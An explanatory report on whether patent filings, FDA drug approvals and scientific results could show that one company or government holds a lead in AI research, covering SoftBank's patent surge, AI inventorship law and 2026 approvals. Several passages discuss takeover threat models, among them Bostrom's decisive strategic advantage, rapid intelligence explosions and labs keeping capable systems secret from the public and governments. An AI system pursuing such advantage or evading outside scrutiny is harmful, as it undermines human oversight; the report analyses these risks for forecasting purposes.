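# Whether patents, drug approvals and scientific breakthroughs reveal a lead in AI research

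## What a lead in AI research is and how inventions might reveal it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do some of the work in scientific and technical research, including research on AI itself. An AI research lead is a period in which one actor's AI makes discoveries that others cannot yet match. The actor might be a company or a government, and the discoveries might be drugs, theorems, software or better AI.

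Outsiders have few direct ways of seeing such a lead. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, examine the possibility that AI will speed up its own improvement so much that years of progress take months. They note that companies use the relevant systems internally first, and that much automation could happen without outsiders knowing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists many of the most informative measures as proprietary, including the number of experiments AI agents complete and the share of code they write. Companies do publish some figures, such as Anthropic's report that AI carried out 1% of its research and development work with only broad human oversight in March 2026, and 26% by August. But the companies choose what to publish, and Chan and colleagues find the coverage incomplete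 and uneven.

Inventions are less direct evidence of a lead. An indicator is something outsiders can count that may reveal a lead, such as patents, drug approvals, product launches or solved scientific problems. Its baseline is what its rate would be without the lead, and a burst is a rise well above that baseline. Because an inventor can file for one invention in a dozen countries, it makes more sense to count patent families than individual patents. A patent family is all the patent documents, in any country, that cover one invention. A burst can also have an ordinary cause, such as a company changing its filing policy or a regulator clearing a backlog. A burst that occurs without a lead is called a false alarm. A miss is a lead that produces no burst.

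### Why a lead might produce inventions

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human research labour would probably compress decades of progress into years or months, producing inventions at an unusual rate. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. On the trends of early 2025, the number of AI systems of a given ability that companies could run was growing about 25-fold a year, because running costs were falling roughly tenfold and the computing power available to run them was growing about 2.5-fold. This growth hardly affects total research effort while AI does a small part of the research. Once AI does as much research as all human researchers together, the total starts to grow at something close to AI's rate.

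Technological progress grows more slowly than research effort, because the easy discoveries run out and people working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over a decade to produce a century of technological progress in that time. In their conservative scenario, it grows about ten-million-fold, even though the largest training runs have stopped growing. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. Their argument is about AI in general, and it applies to a single leader only if that leader has AI systems capable of research and the others do not.

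A decade earlier, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) asked whether one project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination, and whether the authorities would foresee this. Bostrom thought it feasible to keep track of the leading project, since watching the several best-resourced ones might be enough and capable researchers leave a trail of papers, degrees and conference talks. Projects that were secret from the outset would be harder to find. Some breakthroughs are also hard to forecast, and officials might fail to understand their significance, so he would not rule out a total intelligence failure. He had in mind the surveillance of people and projects, whereas counting inventions requires no access to either but works only if the inventions are made public.

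Some doubt that a small group could get so far ahead. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, includes a reply by Paul Christiano, who points out that new technologies usually spread. A small group with an advantage normally sells or leases it, because a technology is worth more when it can be used more widely. To outcompete the rest of the world, a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity, which Christiano thought conceivable but unlikely. A far smaller lead would still matter to rivals and governments, and if Christiano is right that the leader would normally sell or lease its technology, the lead would also be fairly easy to see.

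### Three expectations about what outsiders would see

The heads of the AI companies mostly expect a visible burst. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) collects their forecasts. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicts that AI will let biologists make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in five to ten years. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that the time it takes to design a drug might fall from an average of ten years to months or even weeks. Agrawal and colleagues advise discounting these forecasts somewhat, because optimism helps the companies raise money. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect a burst, but not in every field. They predict the largest gains where researchers can work by reasoning or simulation, as in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. AI solved a run of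 mathematical problems in 2026, which fits that prediction.

Many economists and people in medicine expect trials, experiments and regulators to hold output back. Daron Acemoglu, whom Agrawal and colleagues quote, estimates that AI will raise economic output by no more than 0.9% over ten years. He leaves out a revolution in science because he thinks one is unlikely in that time. Chad Jones has considered much faster growth as a thought experiment, but his recent model with Tonetti is more cautious. Tasks in the model depend on one another, so the slowest-improving ones limit total output, which is only 4% above its ordinary path after 20 years and 19% above it after 40. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which transformed economies without resembling a superintelligent agent.

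The case is strongest in medicine. Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, argues that regulation and slow, laborious clinical trials will constrain medicine more than ever in the age of AI, and that spending billions on faster pre-clinical research will not change this. Vas Narasimhan runs the Swiss drug company Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, so he has a stake in both industries. According to Kahan (2026), in the Hebrew-language *Drug Giant's CEO Cools the Enthusiasm*, he does not expect AI to cure cancer within a decade and says we understand only about 5% of what happens in the human body.

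Some early evidence points to the same thing across the sciences. Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. The researchers said they saved about seven hours a week by using AI, and nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses (Gamble, 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*). AI was helping much less at the laboratory bench (Hall, 2026, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*). These are self-reports from scientists using widely available tools, so they don't show whether any one actor has a lead, but they do show where discoveries might pile up before any indicator detects them.

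MacAskill and Moorhouse answer the bottleneck objection by arguing that overall progress is an average, so medicine could stand still while mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields supplied the century of progress. They add that abundant AI labour would design better experiments, get more out of existing data and make new laboratories worth building. As a precaution, they raise the growth in AI research effort that their argument requires from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, and still find that projected growth exceeds it by a wide margin. They may well be right about the average. But they and their critics hardly disagree about which indicators would move last, and an observer counting drug approvals would see very little of a century of progress that happened mainly in mathematics and software.

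A third expectation is that the leader will hide its most capable systems. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Twenty gave a clear view on whether companies would release models able to speed up AI research. Half of these expected the models to stay internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend. The sample was small and not random (182 people received invitations), so the researchers' reasons are more informative than the proportions.

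The most common reason for holding a model back, which came up in 12 interviews, was that releasing it would help competitors. The shortage of computing power came up in ten, since chips that are serving customers can't be used for research. Security came up in six, including the risk that others would copy the model's abilities from its answers. The need for revenue and investment, which is a reason to release a model, came up in ten. One startup founder thought people overrated the chances of secrecy, because holding a model back is expensive and the companies have to keep raising billions.

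*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* (2025), a fairly careful forum post, adds political motives for secrecy. A company might fear that public alarm would lead its government to shut it down, slow it or nationalise it. It might also fear that a hostile state would steal the system, or that rivals would race harder if they knew how far behind they were. The government itself might want secrecy for military reasons. The post also lists objections: employees leak, foreign intelligence services would probably find out, data centres are hard to hide, and raising capital is much easier in public. It concludes that a secret intelligence explosion is somewhat unlikely but plausible.

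Most of these reasons concern the model. Hiding its inventions is a separate decision, and a company can keep a model to itself while publishing everything the model finds. Companies had commercial reasons to hide inventions long before AI. A patent gives its owner exclusive rights in exchange for publishing the invention. The alternative is a trade secret, where the law protects commercially valuable information as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, observes that even a brief period of exclusive knowledge can be profitable, for example to a firm that learns first that a market-moving technology has become feasible and trades on it. He also explains that AI companies published so much anyway because the best researchers wanted to build reputations and preferred employers who let them publish.

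### Whose lead, and how long it lasts

An AI developer has a lead over rivals if it is ahead of the other leading developers, and a lead over the public if it is ahead only of what the public can use or knows about. Leads over the public are common, because a developer may have an unreleased model that it uses or tests internally. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that OpenAI was briefing officials in Washington on such a model, Astra, which the company said had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. That was good evidence of a lead over the public but much weaker evidence of a lead over rivals, who might have had unreleased models of their own. Independent rediscovery, in which someone else finds the same thing without access to the first finder's work, helps to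 distinguish the two kinds of lead. If a rival independently rediscovers a result within weeks, any lead over that rival on that problem was short.

Every indicator of a lead has a delay between a discovery and its appearance in the indicator. An indicator is useful only if this delay is shorter than the lead, because otherwise the lead would be over before the discovery appeared.

Bostrom's book compares six technology races of the twentieth century, among them the fission bomb, the first satellites and the intercontinental missile, and puts the gaps between the leader and the nearest follower at very roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. Patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after filing. A warning that late would have arrived during three of those leads and after the other three had ended. Leads in AI may be at the short end of this range. Chan and colleagues cite an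 estimate from May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by four months, though this is the gap between two classes of model, not between the leader and its closest rival.

A lead of a few months can be large if progress is accelerating. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, a project starts six months ahead of its rival. After nine months, its AI contributes more to its own improvement than all outside effort does. Three months later, the AI is strongly superintelligent, while the rival is still three months short of the nine-month mark. An indicator with an 18-month delay would show nothing from that year until after the leader had reached superintelligence. Chan and colleagues calculate that, if AI took over all AI research and no other bottleneck appeared, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half. A four-month lead would then equal more than three years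 of progress at today's pace, but patent offices and drug regulators would not speed up to match.

### How much a burst should change one's mind

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that some company has a lead, and that a burst in some indicator is 60% likely if there is a lead and 20% likely if there is none. In 100 such situations, 20 would involve a lead, and 12 of those would show a burst. The other 80 would involve no lead, but 16 of them would also show a burst. A lead would therefore be present in 12 of the 28 situations with a burst, so seeing a burst should raise the observer's estimate from 20% to about 43%. A lead would also be present in 8 of the 72 situations without a burst, so seeing no burst should lower the estimate to about 11%.

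The ratio between the two likelihoods determines how much the evidence changes the odds of a lead. Here a burst is three times as likely with a lead as without one, so seeing one triples the odds from 1:4 to 3:4, though a false alarm is still more likely than a lead. The absence of a burst is half as likely with a lead as without one, so it halves the odds from 1:4 to 1:8.

The three expectations in effect disagree about the 60% chance of a burst if there is a lead. Those who expect a visible burst would put it higher, at least for mathematics and software. Bottlenecks lower it for any period shorter than the indicator's delay, and so does secrecy. If a leader hid enough to lower it to 25%, a burst would raise the estimated chance of a lead only from 20% to 24%, and no burst would lower it to 19%, so the indicator would be close to useless. The 20% chance of a burst without a lead has to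 be estimated separately, from how often the indicator has jumped for ordinary reasons in the past.

An observer also cannot treat every burst of patents or products as separate evidence of a lead, because several bursts may have the same cause. If patents and product launches both rise because every company has started using the same commercially available AI, counting the two rises separately would make a lead look far more likely than it is.

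## Patents on generative AI: SoftBank's thousands and OpenAI's thirty-five

Patents are the easiest indicator to count. Patent offices publish applications in a standard form that anyone can search, with a filing date, a technical class and the names of the owner and inventors. But an observer has to wait for publication and then work out what the count means.

### From filing to grant

A patent application describes an invention and ends with claims, which set out what the applicant wants exclusive rights to. After filing, the applicant has 12 months to file in other countries while keeping the original date. One way to do this is an international application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which postpones most national filings until 30 months after the first filing. Patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after the first filing, whether or not an examiner has looked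 at it. The discovery may be older, since a company can test an invention for a year before filing.

The examiner compares the claims with earlier publications and usually objects to some of them. The applicant then narrows the claims, argues or gives up. According to Yasuda's *Recent Initiatives of the Japan Patent Office* (2025), a Japanese-language presentation, getting a patent in 2023 typically took 14 months in Japan, 16 in China, 20 in South Korea and about 25 in the United States and Europe. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because Japan's is measured from when the applicant asks for an examination, which can be up to three years after filing.

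In the United States, an applicant can also delay publication by asking the patent office, when filing, not to publish the application at 18 months. The applicant must certify that it has not filed and will not file for the same invention in a country that does publish at 18 months. The office then publishes the application only if it grants a patent. An applicant who later files abroad must notify the American office within 45 days. A leader could hide a burst of applications for about two years this way, though it would give up foreign protection. Graham and Hegde, in *Disclosing Patents' Secrets* (2015), found that most eligible applicants let the office publish anyway. Government secrecy orders, which the applicant doesn't choose, can hide an application for much longer.

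### A doubling in one year

In July 2026 the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, released *Patent Trends Update in GenAI*, a report on patents for generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, code and other content. According to the report, patent offices published 18,862 patent families on generative AI in 2024 and 37,808 in 2025, which together exceed the total for the previous decade. The annual number doubled in 2025, after growing by an average of about 45% a year between 2017 and 2023.

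WIPO attributes the burst to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which increased research and commercial interest. The effect appeared in the patent data about 18 months after companies began filing. Most of the families published in 2025 therefore reflect what companies were doing in the second half of 2023 and the first half of 2024, when the applications were filed.

The ranking of owners changed even more than the total. The table lists some of the largest owners by number of published patent families.

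| Owner | 2014–2023 | 2024–2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank (Japan) | 7 | 2,978 | 2,985 |
| Tencent (China) | 2,074 | 628 | 2,702 |
| Ping An Insurance (China) | 1,564 | 676 | 2,240 |
| Baidu (China) | 1,234 | 668 | 1,902 |
| State Grid (China) | 291 | 853 | 1,144 |
| Alphabet (United States) | 443 | 640 | 1,083 |
| Microsoft (United States) | 377 | 488 | 865 |

SoftBank, a telecommunications and investment group, went from seven patent families to first place in generative AI patenting. OpenAI, whose product had started the generative AI wave, had 35 patent filings worldwide in late 2025, mostly on product features such as text editing and image generation. WIPO thinks OpenAI relies mainly on trade secrets and speed.

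A ranking by patent count would therefore put SoftBank about 85 times ahead of OpenAI, which does not reflect the relative quality of their models. WIPO names OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as the developers whose models set expectations for the most capable systems in 2024, and it credits OpenAI's o1 with bringing step-by-step reasoning to prominence late that year. Of the three, only Google appears among the 25 largest patent owners, through its parent company, Alphabet, which ranks seventh. An insurance company ranks third.

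### How SoftBank came to file so many

WIPO attributes SoftBank's rise to its strategic shift towards AI. The group has built large computing centres, become one of OpenAI's biggest investors and begun to develop a Japanese-language model. This shift explains why SoftBank would want AI patents, but other companies made similar investments without filing thousands of applications in a single year. SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, has described something closer to a campaign to file patents.

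Fortune (2023) reported that Son told shareholders in June 2023 he had come up with more than 600 inventions since the previous October. He would pitch an idea to ChatGPT and go back and forth with it until the feedback was positive, and he had teams on standby around the clock to receive the results. A month later, *CEO Message* (Son, 2023) put the figure at about 630 in eight months, mostly related to superintelligent AI. Son expected most of the inventions to be duds. His staff also submitted about 52,000 suggestions in ten days to a company-wide competition for uses of generative AI, held in May and June 2023.

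WIPO found that SoftBank filed virtually all of its patent families in 2023 and that they were published in 2025. Since publication comes about 18 months after filing, SoftBank must have filed most of them in the second half of 2023, straight after the competition and Son's announcement. Son did not say how many of the ideas became patent applications, and 630 would not be enough to account for nearly 3,000 families. The link to the competition is therefore an inference, though it seems a fairly safe one.

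Son also had an economic reason for not being selective. Warwick's *In the quest for AI immortality, Son also rises* quotes him as saying that one or two smash hits in a hundred would pay for everything. Japan's fees suit that strategy because a company can file thousands of cheap applications and wait to see which are worth pursuing. Filing costs 14,000 yen, or about $100 at the time, plus the cost of writing the application. The examination fee is roughly ten times the filing fee, but the applicant has three years to decide whether to pay it.

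SoftBank's rules for a 2025 student contest give some idea of how it turns short suggestions into applications. Entrants hand over their patent rights, and the group's intellectual property staff decide what to file. The staff can add their own examples to the text, which the students don't review. If SoftBank later sells or licenses a patent, the inventor receives a third of the profit. The contest came after the burst, so SoftBank may have handled the 2023 ideas differently.

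SoftBank's patent drive also went beyond generative AI. The Japan Patent Office's *Business-Related Inventions* (2025), a Japanese-language survey, covers inventions that carry out business methods by computer. SoftBank filed 1,141 applications in Japan mainly about such inventions between 2015 and 2019, and 9,317 between 2020 and 2023. The number that also involved AI rose from 31 to 2,434. Over the whole period, SoftBank filed about 11 times as many of these AI-related applications as Hitachi, the next largest applicant.

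Japan's annual output of generative AI patent families rose from 398 in 2023 to 3,835 in 2025, the fastest growth of any leading country. But SoftBank's patent campaign distorted the national figures, and without the company the 2025 total would have been about 860.

SoftBank's burst of patents had some connection to OpenAI's lead in AI, because Son was developing his ideas with OpenAI's model, but it was not evidence that SoftBank led in AI research. The same thing could happen on a larger scale whenever a leader sells access to its models, since the inventions would then appear under its customers' names. The patents were also late evidence, because anyone who read about Son's speech in June 2023 knew of the inventions at least 18 months before the patent offices published them.

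### Patents on AI and patents on what AI invents

WIPO counts patents whose subject is generative AI, such as a new way to train a model or a use of a chatbot in customer service. People may have come up with all of these inventions. A lead in AI research could instead produce patents on batteries, alloys or drugs, which patent offices would file under chemistry or medicine with no link to AI. WIPO also tracks generative AI for molecules, genes and proteins, which is closer to this kind of research. It found 523 patent families in 2023, 397 in 2024 and 766 in 2025, or about 2% of that year's total. But these patents mainly cover AI methods, and a drug found with those methods could have a separate patent that doesn't mention AI.

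The law gives applicants a reason not to mention AI's role in an invention. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied for patents on a drinks container and a flashing light and named his AI system, DABUS, as the only inventor. The patent office refused to process the applications. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court upheld the refusal because the Patent Act calls an inventor an "individual", which the court read as a human being. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

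Thaler had insisted that no human contributed, so the court did not have to decide how to treat inventions that a person and an AI system make together. The patent office's guidance of February 2024 required that at least one person contribute significantly to each claimed invention. The office withdrew that guidance in November 2025. Examiners now treat AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or software, and apply the traditional test of whether a person conceived the invention. Conception means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention.

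This still allows inventors to use AI extensively. A chemist who asks a model for candidates, recognises a good one and works out how to make it may well count as the inventor. An applicant who wrote that the invention came entirely from the model would risk losing the patent. The application has to explain how to make and use the invention, but not how anyone thought of it. The statute also provides that "patentability shall not be negated by the manner in which the invention was made."

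Japan's Intellectual Property High Court also ruled against Thaler in January 2025. The Japan Patent Office's Japanese-language *Research Report on the Protection of AI Inventions* (2026) covers what companies and legal experts told consultants about possible reforms. The companies disagreed about whether the law should protect inventions that AI makes autonomously, but many companies and experts thought the existing rules on inventors could handle inventions people make with AI's help.

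Anyone looking for inventions made by AI therefore has to rely on indirect signs. One is a sudden rise in the number of patents per named inventor, since a few people supervising a capable system could patent far more inventions than they could make alone. But a high rate could also come from someone with a notebook, a chatbot and a large legal department; Son's was about 80 inventions a month.

### Ordinary causes of a burst

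Patent counts have jumped many times for reasons unrelated to AI. In the State Street Bank case of 1998, an American appeals court ruled that business methods were not excluded from patents. Interest spread to Japan, where applications mainly about business methods rose from 2,511 in 1999 to 11,540 in 2000. The Japan Patent Office eventually granted only 834 of the applications filed in 2000, or 13% of those that reached a decision. The ruling had changed what people thought they could patent, and applications more than quadrupled in a year without a comparable increase in good inventions.

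Subsidies can also inflate patent counts. Chinese local governments spent years paying people to file patents, and Dang and Motohashi estimated in *Patent Statistics: A Good Indicator for Innovation in China?* (2015) that these programmes had raised patent counts by more than 30%. In 2021 the national patent office ordered subsidies for applications to end by June of that year, and all financial support for patents to end by 2025. Even so, China received 101,459 applications on core AI technology in 2023 and the United States received 19,336, according to the Japan Patent Office's *Recent Trends in AI-related Inventions* (2026). In 2014 China had received fewer than half as many as the United States. Subsidies can explain only part of this rise. China also has a great many AI researchers, and its state companies and universities have had their own reasons to pursue patents, including official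 targets.

AI may soon also make patents cheaper to write. According to Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*, current and former lawyers for Google and Meta told a conference that experienced attorneys often prefer AI-drafted applications in blind tests. If drafting becomes nearly free, companies will file on ideas that weren't previously worth a lawyer's time. Patent counts would then rise at every company with access to the tools, and an observer still using the old baseline would see a burst of filings at each one.

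### Filters, and how long they take

A common way to separate important patents from the rest is to count only international patent families, those with filings in more than one country. Protecting an invention abroad means paying for translations, lawyers and fees in each country, so an applicant who does it probably expects the invention to be valuable.

Counting only international patent families makes a large difference. About 9% of the generative AI families of 2025 were international. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of international families grew by 71%, while the total grew by about 170%. In business-related inventions from 2015 to 2023, Chinese applicants had more than four times as many families as American applicants, but the Americans had about 65% more international families.

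Counting only international patent families also removes most of SoftBank's lead. The company ranked third in the world for business-related families first filed between 2020 and 2023, with 9,686. It was not in the top ten for international families, where the tenth company had 587, so at most about 6% of SoftBank's families were international. Toyota ranked first for international families with 1,676, although it was outside the top ten when all families were counted.

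The delay this adds depends on how "international" is defined. The Japanese survey counts a family as international once it includes an application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty. Such applications are also published 18 months after the first filing, so this definition adds almost no delay. WIPO counts a family as international only once it has appeared in two or more jurisdictions. If the applicant uses the treaty's full 30 months before filing nationally, a second national publication may not appear until about three years after the first filing. Some of the 2025 families will therefore become international later, and the 9% understates the eventual share.

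Another filter is to count only granted patents, which an examiner has at least checked. This would have revealed the weakness of Japan's boom of 2000, but only after years of examination. It may work less well today. The Japan Patent Office has granted more than 80% of the 2021 business-method applications it has decided, partly because applicants can drop weak ones before paying for an examination. SoftBank had until the second half of 2026 to request examination of its 2023 applications, so its final success rate may not be clear before 2028.

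Citations are a better measure of influence. When later patents cite an invention often, other people have probably built on it. But analysts often allow five years after publication for citations to build up, so they measure an invention's influence six and a half years after filing. That delay is longer than any of the six technological leads that Bostrom compared.

Newer methods analyze the text of patents. Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (2021), treat a patent as important if its wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. The comparison with earlier patents can be made on the day of publication, but the comparison with later ones takes as many years as waiting for citations. Novel wording can also mislead, because terminology changes. WIPO thinks that patents on "autoregressive models" have grown slowly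 partly because applicants now call the same things "large language models".

For an observer who needs an answer within two years, the international filter is probably the best of these. It would have cast doubt on SoftBank's first place almost as soon as the applications were published. It wouldn't have helped to identify OpenAI, because filtering can't reveal patents that a company hasn't filed.

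### What is known about AI's effect on patenting

The best-known estimate of how much AI increases patenting turned out to be unusable. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper called *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described a large American company that gave 1,018 scientists an AI tool for discovering materials, in random order. Toner-Rodgers reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and that new product prototypes rose by 17%. He also reported that their patents contained more new technical terms, so by that measure the extra patents seemed to be of good quality.

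The subject needed this kind of evidence. Because the tool was assigned at random, readers could attribute the extra patents to AI, and the paper followed the discoveries through to products. Daron Acemoglu and his MIT colleague David Autor praised it publicly. In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials science raised doubts about the work with the two economists, who took the matter to MIT. In May, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the "provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Toner-Rodgers was no longer at the university. MIT did not publish its findings, citing student privacy.

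Patents are public, so outsiders could in principle have checked the claim about filings, but Toner-Rodgers never named the company. Articles about AI and innovation still cite his figure of 39%, but an observer should not use it to estimate how large a burst of filings a lead would cause.

The more reliable evidence from 2025 and 2026 is counts of AI patents, which show different trends. *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026), from IFI CLAIMS, a company that sells patent data, reports 107,279 AI patents granted worldwide in 2025, 83% more than three years earlier. In the United States, AI grants were about 7% below their 2023 level, although grants for generative AI had risen 11% in a year. In Japan, applications on core AI technology have been flat in recent years, at about 2,400 in 2023, while the wider group that includes uses of AI reached about 11,400. The notable growth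 between 2022 and 2023 was in business uses.

None of these series measures how much AI contributed to an invention. The American one fell during two years in which AI models improved quickly, perhaps partly because patents take about two years to be granted after filing. Many American patents granted in 2025 came from applications filed in 2023 or earlier, when the models companies could use for research were much weaker.

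## Drug approvals in 2026 and the AI-designed drugs still in trials

Drug approvals lag even further behind discovery than granted patents do, but they are much harder to inflate. SoftBank could file patent applications for about $100 each. To sell a new drug in the United States, a company has to convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks, which usually takes years of trials in patients.

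### From target to approval

A drug project usually starts with a target, such as a protein that researchers think contributes to a disease. Chemists look for compounds that act on the target, then make and test variants until one seems potent and safe enough to be a candidate. Animal safety tests and manufacturing work then take about a year. After that, the company sends the FDA an investigational new drug application and can start giving the drug to people 30 days later unless the agency objects.

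Phase 1 trials test safety and dosage, usually in a few dozen people. Phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug works, often in one or two hundred patients. Phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands. *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors* (2021), by the trade group BIO and two data companies, reports how long each stage took and how many drugs got through it from 2011 to 2020.

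| Stage | Average duration | Share of drugs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | 91% |

Multiplying the four shares gives about an 8% chance that a drug entering trials reaches the market, which takes an average of 10.5 years. Phase 2 has the lowest success rate because it is often the first real test of whether acting on the target helps patients. The work before trials adds about 5.5 years, according to a widely used 2010 estimate by Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly.

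So far, AI has mainly shortened the work before trials. Even if it could produce a candidate instantly, the average drug would still need a year of preparation and 10.5 years of trials and review.

### When a compound designed today could be approved

If an AI system designed an excellent drug candidate in December 2026, the FDA would, at the average pace, approve it in mid-2038.

A very effective cancer drug can win approval much faster. Daraxonrasib, a pancreatic cancer drug from Revolution Medicines, entered its first human trial in May 2022 and was approved in August 2026. After a year of preparation, a new compound that moved at that speed would reach the market in early 2032. AstraZeneca's lung cancer drug osimertinib took two years and eight months from its first patient to approval in 2015. The FDA accepted evidence that tumours had shrunk, without waiting for a phase 3 trial. The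 review took about five months, and the agency has since completed a review in 40 days. A compound that matched osimertinib in trials and had a 40-day review could win approval in the spring of 2030.

Nirmatrelvir, the main ingredient of the Covid-19 pill Paxlovid, was developed even faster. Pfizer's chemists first made it in July 2020. The FDA authorised emergency use 17 months later and gave full approval in May 2023. The agency's count of new drugs includes only the full approval. At that pace, a compound first made today would enter the count in late 2029. But Pfizer could build on earlier work on a related virus, patients were easy to find, and the trial could measure the outcome within weeks.

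Regulators may shorten these times further. Prime Therapeutics' *Trending Topics & Drug Approvals* (2026) describes two trials that will report data to the FDA in real time and plans for a wider pilot. This could reduce the wait between phases, but researchers would still have to follow patients long enough to see whether they improved.

### At least 50 approvals by late November

The FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* lists 46 drugs by 9 October, as many as in all of 2025. A novel drug is one never before approved or marketed in the United States. *Bayer wins FDA nod for a new kind of blood thinner* (Bell, 2026) reports the approval of asundexian on 9 November. The Priority Review's weekly digest *Obesity, AstraZeneca, and Novartis* (2026) adds venglustat for a form of Gaucher disease and giredestrant for breast cancer. The same site's *FDA actions, week of November 23, 2026* (2026) adds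 bezuclastinib for gastrointestinal tumours. These four drugs bring the total to at least 50 by 24 November.

News coverage can make the number of new drugs look larger. *November FDA Approvals Bring New Options Across 5 Cancers* (McCormick, 2026) includes an injectable form of amivantamab and a new use of durvalumab, but the FDA first approved both drugs years ago. The official count covers only the FDA's main drug centre, so it leaves out vaccines and gene therapies, which another centre reviews. With those included, the 2025 total was 58.

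The FDA had approved 45 novel drugs by the end of September 2026, about 40% more than the 32 it had approved by the same point in 2025. The 2025 figure is the year's total of 46 minus the 14 approvals in the last three months: two in October (BioCentury, *FDA approved two NMEs in October*, 2025), five in November (BioCentury, *FDA approved five NMEs in November*, 2025) and seven in December (Eglovitch, *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, half for rare diseases*, 2026).

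The 2026 pace looks much less impressive against a longer baseline. The FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) puts the average for 2016 to 2025 at about 47 approvals a year. The yearly totals ranged from 22 in 2016 to 59 in 2018, with a standard deviation of about 10. If approvals continue at the same pace, 2026 will end with about 56, one standard deviation above the average and below the record. The count nearly tripled between 2016 and 2018, before any modern AI system could have contributed.

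A stricter count includes only drugs that work in a new way. In *Every breakthrough in medicine in 2026... so far*, Hume (2026) judged that 23 of the first 46 approvals of 2026 had new mechanisms. The FDA counted 20 out of 46 for 2025. The difference is small, and Hume and the agency may have used different criteria. Some of the 2026 drugs are nonetheless major advances. Daraxonrasib roughly doubled median survival in patients with previously treated pancreatic cancer, and it acts on RAS, a family of cancer proteins that drug developers had struggled to target for decades.

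### Why recent AI cannot explain the rise

Most of these drugs are much older than the AI models of 2025 and 2026. The table shows how far back researchers can trace six of them.

| Drug and use | Early record | FDA approval |
|---|---|---|
| Gedatolisib, breast cancer | Chemists published its structure in 2010 | July 2026 |
| Orforglipron, obesity | Eli Lilly licensed it from Chugai in 2018 | April 2026 |
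| Baxdrostat, high blood pressure | CinCor licensed it from Roche in 2019 | May 2026 |
| Asundexian, stroke prevention | Phase 2 trials began in 2020 | November 2026 |
| Lirafugratinib, bile duct cancer | First human trial began in 2020 | September 2026 |
| Daraxonrasib, pancreatic cancer | First human trial began in May 2022 | August 2026 |

All six molecules existed before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Some other drugs on the list are older still. Japan approved the antibiotic tebipenem pivoxil in 2009, and French doctors were prescribing tiratricol in the 1970s. One of the "novel" drugs is an eye version of bevacizumab, which the FDA approved for cancer in 2004. The FDA says it classes some products as new for administrative purposes even though they closely resemble approved ones.

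AI could still have helped at the end of the process. Drug companies use language models to draft trial reports, and the FDA gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025. These tools may have saved some weeks of work. But many companies had access to such tools, so any effect on approvals would not suggest that one of them had a lead.

A lead that began in 2025 or 2026 would not have changed the number of drug approvals in 2026. In the earlier calculation, this means a rise in approvals was about as likely with a lead as without one, so an observer who thought there was a 20% chance of a lead should keep that estimate.

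### What else could have raised the count

Faster reviews are one possible explanation. In 2025 the FDA began piloting national priority vouchers, which aim to cut reviews from 10–12 months to one or two for products that serve national health priorities. BioCentury's *Six first-in-class approvals in August* (2026) reports that the agency approved daraxonrasib 40 days after submission, so the company must have applied in mid-July. An ordinary priority review takes about eight months from submission. Without the voucher, the approval would probably have come in March 2027 and counted towards that year's total.

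Faster reviews can temporarily raise the number of approvals without any new discoveries. If the FDA cut every review from ten months to two at the start of a year, it would approve 20 months' worth of drugs in those 12 months. Approvals would jump from 47 to about 78, then fall back to 47 the next year. There are too few vouchers to cause a jump that large, and not all of them go to new drugs. The first approval under the voucher programme was for an old antibiotic, Augmentin XR, whose maker wanted to relaunch it.

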